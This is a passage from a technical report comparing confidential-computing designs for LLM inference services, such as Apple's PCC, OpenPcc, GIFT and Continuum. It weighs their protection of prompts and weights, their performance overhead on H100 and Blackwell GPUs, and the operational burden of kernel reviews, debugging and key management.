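NVIDIA lists "vulnerable inference code inside the CVM" (confidential virtual machine) among the dangers that the architecture doesn't protect against. Cohere says attestation detects attempts to substitute different code, but its threat model doesn't mention flaws in the approved code.

The result changes if the bug is in the API server, where Anthropic's 2025 design leaves prompts readable. In PCC, Model Vault Encrypted and OpenPcc, an attacker who breaks into the load balancer or gateway gets only ciphertext. GIFT has both this protection and a loader.

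### How whole-stack services limit the damage

Removing administrative tools makes an intruder's work harder. PCC has no remote shell (a program for typing commands from another computer), no debugging tools and no general-purpose logging. Staff receive only predefined measurements and logs. OpenPcc's design also omits shells, administrator accounts and the tools for installing software. These measures work best against staff who might misuse their access, and less well against an intruder who already runs code in the framework and so doesn't need a shell.

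Apple goes further by allowing only signed code to run on PCC servers and preventing programs from generating new machine code. An intruder would therefore have to build an attack from pieces of the existing software. OpenPcc would be hard to protect this way because vLLM is largely written in Python. Python executes instructions supplied as text, so checking the interpreter's signature wouldn't stop an intruder from giving it new instructions.

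Deleting data after each request limits an intruder's access to past requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a server handles 50 requests at a time and each takes 20 seconds. If deletion works, an intruder finds 50 prompts on arrival and can collect another 150 each minute. Restarting the framework every ten minutes would limit one break-in to about 1,550 prompts, compared with about 216,000 with daily restarts. The intruder could send the malformed request again after each restart, but repeated attacks would be easier to detect. Apple periodically recycles the memory areas that handle user data but does not say how often.

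Complete deletion is difficult. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested serving software that people run on their own computers and found prompts still in memory after the model had finished. Clearing that memory removed much of the text with negligible overhead, but other representations of the prompts could still be recovered. Hardened cloud services may do better, but it is not clear that OpenPcc does. *OpenPcc* states that each request's KV cache is erased before the answer leaves, yet its security analysis relies on the next request to overwrite GPU memory. If the system depends on overwriting, some data will stay in memory until another request needs the space.

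OpenPcc's private key creates a larger problem. The server makes one key pair when it starts and keeps it until it shuts down. Each user's software derives a session key from its own private key and the server's public key, then sends its own public key with the encrypted request. Anyone who stole the server's private key could derive the same session keys and decrypt every request they had recorded since the server started, even if the server had deleted the prompts. A cloud operator could easily record those requests.

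On Google's servers, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A separate process for each request does the first stage of reading network data, which should keep some malformed requests from reaching the shared inference software. The system also replaces that software after a short time. This design borrows part of the loader's approach by moving the most valuable keys away from code that handles untrusted input, but the inference software still works on plaintext.

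PCC also makes it hard for an attacker to target a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user. Each device encrypts its request so that only some of the servers can read it. If an attacker controlled one of 1,000 equally busy servers, about 0.1% of requests would pass through it, and the attacker couldn't direct a particular person's requests there. This doesn't help if an attacker can exploit the same bug on every server, though Apple expects an attack that broad to be noticed.

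In NVIDIA's architecture, the customer controls network connections, logs and where answers may go. By blocking all other outgoing traffic, the customer can keep a compromised framework from sending prompts to an attacker's server. To get the prompts, the attacker would then need to receive answers from the service, which is harder if only the customer's employees can use it.

### The case for keeping the stack together

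Existing software needs few changes to run in a confidential virtual machine. OpenPcc can run vLLM without information flow rules, while GIFT needs a rule for every new kind of kernel.

New features are also easier to add. Many services can force a model's answer into a fixed format, such as a list of fields that another program can read. The framework checks the answer so far and rules out next tokens that would break the format. A framework inside the TEE can read the text it needs for this. With GIFT, developers would have to move this work into the loader or write a kernel for it. The same applies to safety classifiers and other tools that need to read prompts.

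Whole-stack attestation also partly protects the correctness of answers. An operator who modified the framework to skip layers of the model would change its measurement, and the user's device would refuse to connect. If the attestation also covers the weights, it can detect when the operator substitutes a cheaper model. GIFT has no such check. An attacker who exploited a bug after start-up could still alter answers in either design.

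Inspecting the whole stack can reveal problems that a narrow audit would miss. For example, code that accidentally logs prompts might be in the web server, the framework or the operating system. Apple publishes the programs for every part, and Google Cloud says it and Apple developed an open-source host stack for PCC so that outsiders can inspect it. With a loader, outsiders need to examine less code, but the loader's operating system, drivers and kernels still need the same scrutiny.

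Keeping all of vLLM in the virtual machine means trusting about 2.5 times as much code as GIFT-CC requires, by the earlier count. An operator might reasonably accept that to avoid building and maintaining a new interface, although the extra code changes quickly.

### Reviewing every release

vLLM's developers make 7,500 commits a year, or about 144 a week. An operator that trusted all of vLLM and released a new version weekly would have to review that many commits each time. Delaying releases would give reviewers more time but leave known flaws in service for longer.

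NCC Group's (2025) review of Private AI Compute, Google's confidential inference service, illustrates how much work a thorough outside review takes. It took ten consultants 100 person-days, with the technical work running from April to September. A project as busy as vLLM would have received roughly 3,700 commits in those six months. Later reviews could focus on changes, so they should take less work. But an audit of one version provides little assurance about code that developers add afterwards.

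Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a device may send prompts to a version that outsiders haven't yet been able to examine. The log preserves evidence of what ran, which should deter deliberate spying, but it can't undo a leak caused by a bug.

An operator can reduce this burden by writing a smaller framework. Apple did so for PCC, and wrote the parts that control inference and dispatch requests in Swift, a memory-safe language. Such a framework may be safer than vLLM even though all of it is trusted. But the operator then has to add new features itself, and few organisations have Apple's engineering resources. With a loader, an operator can keep using vLLM, and most of the special work goes into the loader and its kernel rules.

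### Sandboxes inside the virtual machine

Continuum, a system from the security company Edgeless Systems, runs the serving framework inside a confidential virtual machine, in a sandbox that restricts what the framework can reach outside itself. The company chose this because frameworks such as vLLM and Triton change so often that attesting and reviewing each version "would be impractical". Attestation instead covers a minimal operating system that controls the sandbox.

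The sandbox uses gVisor, a program that handles an application's requests to the operating system. The framework can communicate only with the GPU and a proxy that encrypts traffic. An attacker who takes over the framework can read plaintext but can't send it to an arbitrary server or write it to an unprotected disk. The framework needs no loader interface or encrypted tokens. This is a useful compromise, although a flaw in gVisor or the GPU driver could let an attacker escape the sandbox.

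Continuum's sandbox doesn't separate users who share a framework. A compromised framework could put Alice's prompt in Bob's answer, and the proxy would encrypt it for Bob. The attack that Shi and colleagues ran against vLLM would probably work on Continuum too, since it runs on the GPU and its output leaves in an ordinary answer. Weights could also leak this way.

Other systems use nested enclaves, which are smaller protected areas inside a confidential virtual machine. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) describes a language model service that protects users' private keys this way. A similar arrangement could keep OpenPcc's key away from vLLM. But these enclaves protect a program from the operating system around it and trust the program itself, so vLLM could still send prompts out if it ran inside one.

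*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar et al., 2025) closes that route by giving each client a separate sandbox. It runs on Intel's TDX without changes to the cloud provider's hypervisor. A small monitor, with more control than the virtual machine's operating-system kernel, receives the client's encrypted data, puts the plaintext in the sandbox and returns the encrypted result. The program can't make requests to the operating system or hypervisor, so a library inside the sandbox supplies functions such as files and memory management. Blocking those requests also prevents some hidden signals, since a malicious program could otherwise encode a prompt in how often it makes them.

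Separate sandboxes would protect Alice from Bob even if both used the same flawed framework. Erebor can share read-only data between sandboxes, which could avoid storing a copy of the weights for each user. But a framework confined to one client can't batch requests from different users. If 50 users each need a new token, a batch reads the weights once for all 50, while 50 separate sandboxes would read them 50 times, which would be very inefficient for a large public service. Zhang and colleagues also designed Erebor for programs that run on the CPU and left accelerators to other research.

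A sandbox like Continuum's is better suited to a service with one customer per machine, such as Model Vault Encrypted. The framework could still batch requests from the customer's employees, and any data that leaked between them would stay within the company. An outside attacker would need access to an employee's account to receive stolen prompts through an answer. The model owner would get less protection, because an employee could also receive the weights this way.

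## What the split costs in speed, development and operation

A trusted loader takes time to forward commands, encrypt tokens and check kernel launches. If it runs in a TEE, the confidential hardware also slows traffic between the processor and the accelerator. Running the whole serving stack in a TEE causes the same slowdown, so the split itself adds only the time the loader's own work takes. Anthropic has published no performance figures for its design, so GIFT is the main evidence.

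### GIFT's throughput

Shi and colleagues used two machines, one with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs and one with a single H100. Only the H100 has a confidential mode. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on vLLM, and OPT models with 13, 30 and 66 billion on DistServe. They tested the largest model of each family only on the A800s, because one H100 wasn't enough to run it. The requests came from ShareGPT (conversations with ChatGPT), HumanEval (programming tasks) and LongBench (summaries of long texts).

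The A800 tests compared GIFT with the unmodified frameworks. The H100 tests compared GIFT-CC with an unprotected framework and with one running entirely inside a TEE. The TEE comparison isolates the overhead of the split.

| Test | Largest loss against an unprotected server | Largest loss against a server already in a TEE | Accelerators needed to match 1,000 unprotected ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT, DistServe, A800 | 2.3% | No TEE | 1,024 |
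| GIFT, vLLM, A800 | 4.1% | No TEE | 1,043 |
| GIFT-CC, vLLM, H100 | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,034 |
| GIFT-CC, DistServe, H100 | 6.7% | 2.4% | 1,072 |
| GIFT-CC, speculative decoding, H100 | 10.7% | 2.1% | 1,120 |

The last column is 1,000 ÷ (1 − loss against an unprotected server), rounded up. With a loss of 6.7%, for example, each accelerator does 93.3% of its former work, so the operator needs 1,000 ÷ 0.933, which rounds up to 1,072 accelerators.

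The two losses in each row are maximums that may come from different models or workloads, so subtracting one from the other would be unsafe. They do limit how much of the total loss the split can account for. In the DistServe test on the H100, the split caused a loss of at most 2.4% on any workload, including the one that lost 6.7% in total. On that workload, the confidential hardware alone must have caused a loss of at least 4.4%, since 0.933 ÷ 0.976 is 0.956. Of the 72 extra accelerators, the hardware therefore accounts for at least 47 and the split for at most 25. With speculative decoding, the hardware accounts for at least 97 of the 120 and the split for at most 23.

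These figures are for servers under heavy load. An operator may care more about how many requests a server can handle within a response-time limit. Within such a limit, GIFT on the A800s handled up to 5% fewer requests per second. GIFT-CC handled 7% fewer than an unprotected server and 4% fewer than one already in a TEE.

GIFT-CC's results come from a single GPU, so DistServe, which normally runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs, had to run both on the same one. The results also exclude the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, so a large model spread over eight confidential GPUs could slow down more.

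### Where the loader's time goes

Forwarding CUDA calls to the loader through shared memory added less than 0.5% overhead in Shi and colleagues' tests. Encrypting tokens also added little overhead because tokens are small. The loader checks most kernels while the GPU is still running earlier ones, which hides the time the checks take. In all the tests, the loader and its checks used less than 1.24 extra processor cores and 130 MB of memory.

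Larger model matrices slow the kernel but don't change how long a check takes. During prefill, the time to check a matrix multiplication depends only on the number of prompts, because all the tokens in a prompt have the same owner.

Attention during decode takes the longest to check because the loader has to go through every cache block the kernel reads. When the kernel's parameter size was below 2,048, the check took longer than the kernel. Small models and models split across many GPUs come closest to this limit. Faster GPUs probably do too, because they shorten the kernels but not the checks. Shi and colleagues suggest spreading the checks over several processor threads but haven't tried this yet.

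GIFT's low losses also depend on three optimisations. Shi and colleagues tested each of them with DistServe, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model and the ShareGPT conversations:

- **Protected swap area.** When GIFT encrypted cache blocks that no longer fitted on the GPU and handed them to the framework, throughput was 11% lower than on an unprotected server. Keeping them unencrypted in the loader's protected memory cut the loss to 1.9%.
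- **Cached index tables.** Reading the table of users' cache blocks from the GPU means waiting for earlier kernels to finish. When the loader kept its own copy, throughput rose by 50%, so without the copy GIFT would run at only two-thirds of its speed.
- **Selective waiting.** A simple way to stop two GPU queues from interfering is to let only one run whenever they might conflict. GIFT waits only for kernels that use the same memory, which raised throughput by 12%.

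For 1,000 accelerators' worth of work, the swap area alone reduces the number of accelerators needed from 1,124 to 1,020. But all three optimisations add code or data to the trusted part. A simpler loader would be easier to review, though considerably slower.

### What confidential mode costs by itself

A GPU in confidential mode calculates about as fast as usual. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell-generation GPU, at 99.8% of its normal speed. However, the transfer speed from main memory to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second. Each transfer also has a fixed set-up time, and transfers run one at a time even when a program tries to run them simultaneously.

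The effect on a complete inference server varies widely between tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* used an H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used one from Google's. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) switched a single H100 between three models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* compared the two modes on B200s, and NVIDIA published its own results for the B300 in July 2026.

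Two of the models in the table have "A3B" or "A4B" in their names, which means they use only about 3 or 4 billion of their parameters for each token. Such models are called mixtures of experts. MiniMax-M2.7 and the large Qwen3.5 model are also mixtures of experts.

| Source | GPU | Model and conditions | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Llama2 7B on vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
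| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, fixed request rate | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, fixed request rate | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13.0% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 27.6% |
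| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |

Some of these figures differ from the published ones because the table always divides by normal throughput. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, and Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode. Both papers divide by the lower, confidential throughput, which gives a larger percentage.

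### Why NVIDIA's figure looks better

NVIDIA claims that confidential inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own results for 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, throughput averaged 96.1% of normal, and the worst result was 92.5%. Only two combinations reached at least 98%.

NVIDIA also used software adapted to confidential mode. One change lets SGLang, the serving framework in the test, prepare its next step while it waits for a token from the GPU. Another makes more use of CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches so that the CPU can start them all with one command.

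CUDA graphs help because each kernel launch takes longer in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured 15.7 microseconds per launch, compared with 3.45 in normal mode. A test program that imitated one decode pass, with about 181 launches, took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode when it launched kernels separately, but only 4% longer when it put them all in one graph. On real models, an unpatched version of SGLang that launched kernels separately lost 35–39% on a single GPU. With full CUDA graphs and the patches, the loss fell below 1%.

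Tinfoil (2026), a vendor of confidential AI services, found a similar range on Blackwell. The time between tokens rose by about 1% with an adapted serving framework and about 30% with an unadapted one. With few simultaneous requests, the time between tokens more than doubled, because a fixed delay on every pass matters more when only a few users share it.

The choice of baseline can change the result as much as the software does. Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-27B with and without a vLLM setting that overlaps the end of one step with the start of the next. The setting normally saves time, but it wastes time in confidential mode because the transfers can't overlap.

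| Mode | Tokens per second with overlap | Tokens per second without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4,522 | 4,153 |
| Confidential | 3,550 | 4,104 |

The experiment gives three valid figures for the overhead of confidential mode. The overhead is 21.5% with vLLM's default setting in both modes, 1.2% with the overlap switched off in both, and 9.2% with the best setting for each mode. The 9.2% figure is the most useful for planning.

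The loss also depends on the workload. GPT-OSS-120B lost only 1.1% because requests arrived slowly enough for the server to keep up in either mode. Swapping models was slow because all the weights had to cross the encrypted connection each time. Wang and colleagues reported that users waited about 280 seconds for the first token in normal mode and 22% longer in confidential mode. If the units are correct, the server was badly overloaded and requests spent most of that time in a queue. In a separate test that limited the number of open requests, throughput fell by 10–17%. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity, but they didn't profile the system to find the cause of the loss.

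Most of these researchers have a stake in the results. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, Intel supported *Confidential LLM Inference*, and the companies behind the two independent Blackwell papers sell confidential computing. Yin and Wang's B300 figures also come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, the results consistently show that well-tuned servers lose a few per cent of their speed and that servers with default settings can lose a quarter or more.

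The penalty may grow with newer hardware. The same vLLM set-up lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on the B300. A faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner but still has to wait for the same transfers. GIFT-CC's results on one H100 are therefore weak evidence of its performance on Blackwell.

It is also unclear whether GIFT could use CUDA graphs, which Shi and colleagues don't list among the features they enabled. A recorded graph repeats the same launches, but the users in the batch change, so the loader would have to check ownership for every kernel before each replay. That seems possible with a new loader interface for recording and replaying graphs, and the operator would still avoid most of the launch overhead.

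### The work of writing rules

GIFT required changing fewer than 120 lines in each framework, but most of the development work was outside those changes. Shi and colleagues also had to write the loader and, partly by hand, the flow rules for 29 kernel families. The paper doesn't report how long this took. As an illustration, if each family took one engineer a week, the rules would take that engineer about seven months.

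One rule covers many variants of a kernel, such as versions for different number formats. The amount of ongoing work therefore depends on how often developers introduce kernels with new data flows. Changes to memory layout may also require work. For example, if a new version of vLLM arranged the KV cache differently, developers might have to revise the attention rule even if the calculation stayed the same.

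Mixtures of experts could be a harder case. The models Shi and colleagues tested use all their weights for every token. A mixture of experts instead uses each token's intermediate data to calculate which groups of weights (experts) to apply. Kernels then usually rearrange the batch to put tokens for the same expert next to each other.

Suppose rearranging the batch moves Alice's token from row 1 to row 40. The loader has to record Alice as the owner of row 40, but the new order exists only on the GPU. Reading it back would make the loader wait in every layer that uses experts, much like the wait for index tables that GIFT avoids. The loader couldn't prepare its own copy in advance, because the order depends on what the users wrote.

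Developers might avoid the wait by writing one rule for the whole sequence of kernels. The batch returns to its original order after the experts finish, so Alice's data would enter and leave in row 1. The loader wouldn't need the order in between, but developers would have to show that the whole sequence keeps the rows separate. This problem and its possible solution are inferences from GIFT's design, and the paper reports no tests on mixture-of-experts models. The problem matters because many of the large models in recent benchmarks are of this type.

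### Features that cross the boundary

A feature fits easily into a split design if the framework can manage it by counting and moving data. If the feature depends on the contents of the data, developers have to move it, change the interface or give it up.

| Feature | What happens to it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Moves to the user's device in GIFT and to the API server in Anthropic's design | Documented |
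| Stopping at a chosen phrase | Moves to the user's device or into the loader | Inferred |
| Constrained output | Moves into the loader or a new kernel | Inferred |
| Speculative decoding | Works in GIFT, but methods that search the text on the CPU have to move | GIFT's support is documented, the limit is inferred |
| Cache offloading on one machine | Needs extra loader calls for the protected swap area | Documented |
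| Cache transfers between machines | Need encryption by the loader | Inferred |
| Kernels compiled at run time | Lost, unless developers compile and approve them in advance | GIFT's refusal is documented, the workaround is inferred |

**Stopping phrases.** Some applications tell the model to stop when it writes a particular phrase. GIFT reveals the model's end token to the framework but not the words in the answer, so the framework can't detect the phrase. The user's device could look for it and cancel the request, but the server would generate a few extra tokens before the cancellation arrived. Moving the search into the loader would avoid this waste but enlarge the trusted code.

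Constrained output forces an answer into a fixed format by having a program mark which tokens the model may choose next. At one bit for each of 150,000 vocabulary entries, the list takes up about 19 KB per user, or 1.2 MB per pass for a batch of 64 users. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured 7 GB per second for transfers of about this size, so sending the lists takes less than 0.2 milliseconds. Security is a larger concern than this delay, because the program has to interpret format descriptions that users supply. If it ran in the loader, a user could attack the loader with a malformed description.

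**Speculative decoding.** To plan memory, the framework needs the number of guessed tokens the model accepted, but not the tokens themselves. Some methods guess the next tokens by searching the earlier text for a similar passage. GIFT encrypts the same token differently each time, so the framework couldn't find a match, and the search would have to run in the loader or on the GPU.

**Cache offloading.** The framework can still decide which cache blocks to move, but each move takes longer in confidential mode. Moving the 400 MB cache of a 1,000-token prompt to a B300 GPU would take about 7 milliseconds normally and about 36 milliseconds in confidential mode.

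Yin and Wang tested a server that had to restore 1.1 GiB of cache for each request. Confidential mode raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and turning off the overlap between steps lowered it to 413 milliseconds. On the RTX Pro 6000, they also set vLLM to store only blocks that had appeared at least twice. This reduced the data leaving the GPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB and cut the wait from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds. Both changes concern scheduling, so in a split design they could probably stay on the untrusted side.

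*Confidential LLM Inference* reports that rented confidential GPUs can't exchange data directly over the network. The data must go through the processor, which limits transfers to 3 GB per second instead of 40. Sending 400 MB would therefore take 133 milliseconds instead of 10. This could make running prefill and decode on different machines too slow to be worthwhile, whether or not the serving stack is split into trusted and untrusted parts.

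Frameworks can compile kernels for a particular model or batch size while the server is running, but both GIFT and Anthropic's design reject kernels that nobody has approved in advance. Developers could compile the likely variants beforehand and let the framework choose among them. A batch size without a matching kernel would have to use a slower, general one.

### Debugging without plaintext

No published source measures the daily burden of running a split service. The restrictions on debugging are documented, but most of the other operating burdens described here are inferences from the designs.

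Confidential mode deliberately disables some of the tools engineers use to find slow code. In the B200 tests, NVIDIA's profiler stopped recording activity on the GPU, and CUDA's event timers sometimes returned negative durations. Programs that time several kernels to find the fastest could therefore pick the wrong one. NVIDIA reports that FlashInfer, a kernel library, now uses a different clock in confidential mode to avoid this.

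To time individual launches, the researchers had to switch the GPU to debug mode, which slowed it down. An operator can't do this on a production machine, because the keyserver should refuse to send keys to a machine with debugging enabled. The researchers also found that programs could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state. In one early test, a workload showed a 16% loss, which fell to 2% after a restart.

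A service with its whole stack in a TEE has the same restrictions, but the split also prevents the framework from calculating anything from the text. Inside a TEE, a framework could count answers that repeat the same sentence 50 times and report only the total. In a split design, the loader or a kernel would have to count them, and each new statistic would be another way for information to leave.

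Suppose users complain that long answers end in gibberish. Engineers can see request lengths, cache addresses and kernel order, but not the text. They could try to reproduce the fault with invented prompts on a test machine, or ask a user to share a conversation. But a test machine with debugging enabled can't decrypt the production weights. If the fault occurs only with those weights, engineers would need an unencrypted copy, which defeats much of the protection, or would have to diagnose the fault from a smaller model.

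Ownership checks can also turn a software fault into an outage. If a new version of vLLM mixes up two users' cache blocks, the loader rejects the launch and their requests fail, which is far better than a leak. But the loader would also reject a harmless launch if the framework reused memory in a way the rule's author hadn't expected. Operators would therefore have to test each new framework version against the loader, even though they don't need to review the framework's code for leaks.

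### Reviews and urgent updates

Anthropic requires several engineers to review each kernel but doesn't report how long this takes. The delay affects performance as well as security. If a new kernel made the service 5% faster, an operator with 1,000 accelerators could do the same work with 953, so the operator would waste the equivalent of about 47 accelerators for as long as the review lasted. That is slightly more than the 43 extra accelerators that GIFT needed in its worst test without confidential hardware. Slow reviews could therefore waste as much capacity as the loader's own processing.

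Engineers can experiment freely on test machines with public weights and invented prompts, so the delay applies only to kernels that are ready for production. Changes to scheduling and batching avoid the delay because that code runs on the untrusted side.

A flaw in the loader requires a faster process. After engineers fix it, the operator has to build and review the new version, add its measurement to the keyserver's policy, restart every loader and then remove the old measurement. Each restart clears the accelerator's memory, so the new loader has to decrypt and load the weights again.

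In Yin and Wang's measurements, loading GPT-OSS-120B in confidential mode took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method. A faster method, which prepares several connections to the GPU in advance, took 8.4 seconds plus about 5 seconds for the preparation. If an operator restarted 5% of the machines at a time, the 20 rounds of loading would take 96 minutes with the default method and about five with the faster one. Waiting for current requests to finish, starting the machines and checking attestations would add to both totals. In a split design the faster loading code would handle plaintext weights, so it would have to be part of the trusted loader.

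Restarting the loader also erases the users' keys and caches. Any prompt still waiting in the framework's queue would be unreadable until the new loader obtained the user's key again. An operator could let each machine finish its queue first, but that would leave a flawed loader running longer.

On the other hand, routine framework updates might become faster. If the loader kept the weights on the accelerator while the framework restarted, the operator wouldn't have to reload them after every update. Shi and colleagues don't say whether GIFT can do this.

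### When keys are unavailable

Loaders that are already running would keep working during a keyserver failure because they hold the data key in memory, but any loader that had to start would be unable to decrypt the weights. Suppose 1,000 machines each restart once every 30 days on average. About eight would restart during a six-hour failure, so the service would lose less than 1% of its machines.

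A failure during an emergency would be much worse. After a power cut, every machine would need the key at once. If engineers had just found a serious flaw in the loader, the operator would have to choose between running the flawed version and shutting down the service. The operator can reduce this risk with several keyservers in different places, though each one is another system to secure.

GIFT-CC's users also depend on attestation, because their devices check it before connecting. If the service that verifies attestations failed, existing connections could continue, but new users couldn't connect. OpenPcc's tokens expire after five minutes, so a system that required a valid token for every request would stop almost entirely soon after the service failed.

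If every copy of the key is lost, the encrypted weights are useless, and the owner has to restore the weights from another copy or train the model again. RAND's strictest level forbids any way to recover a lost key, which protects against thieves but makes accidental loss permanent. A keyserver that holds the key only in memory would need at least one other copy of the server running at all times.
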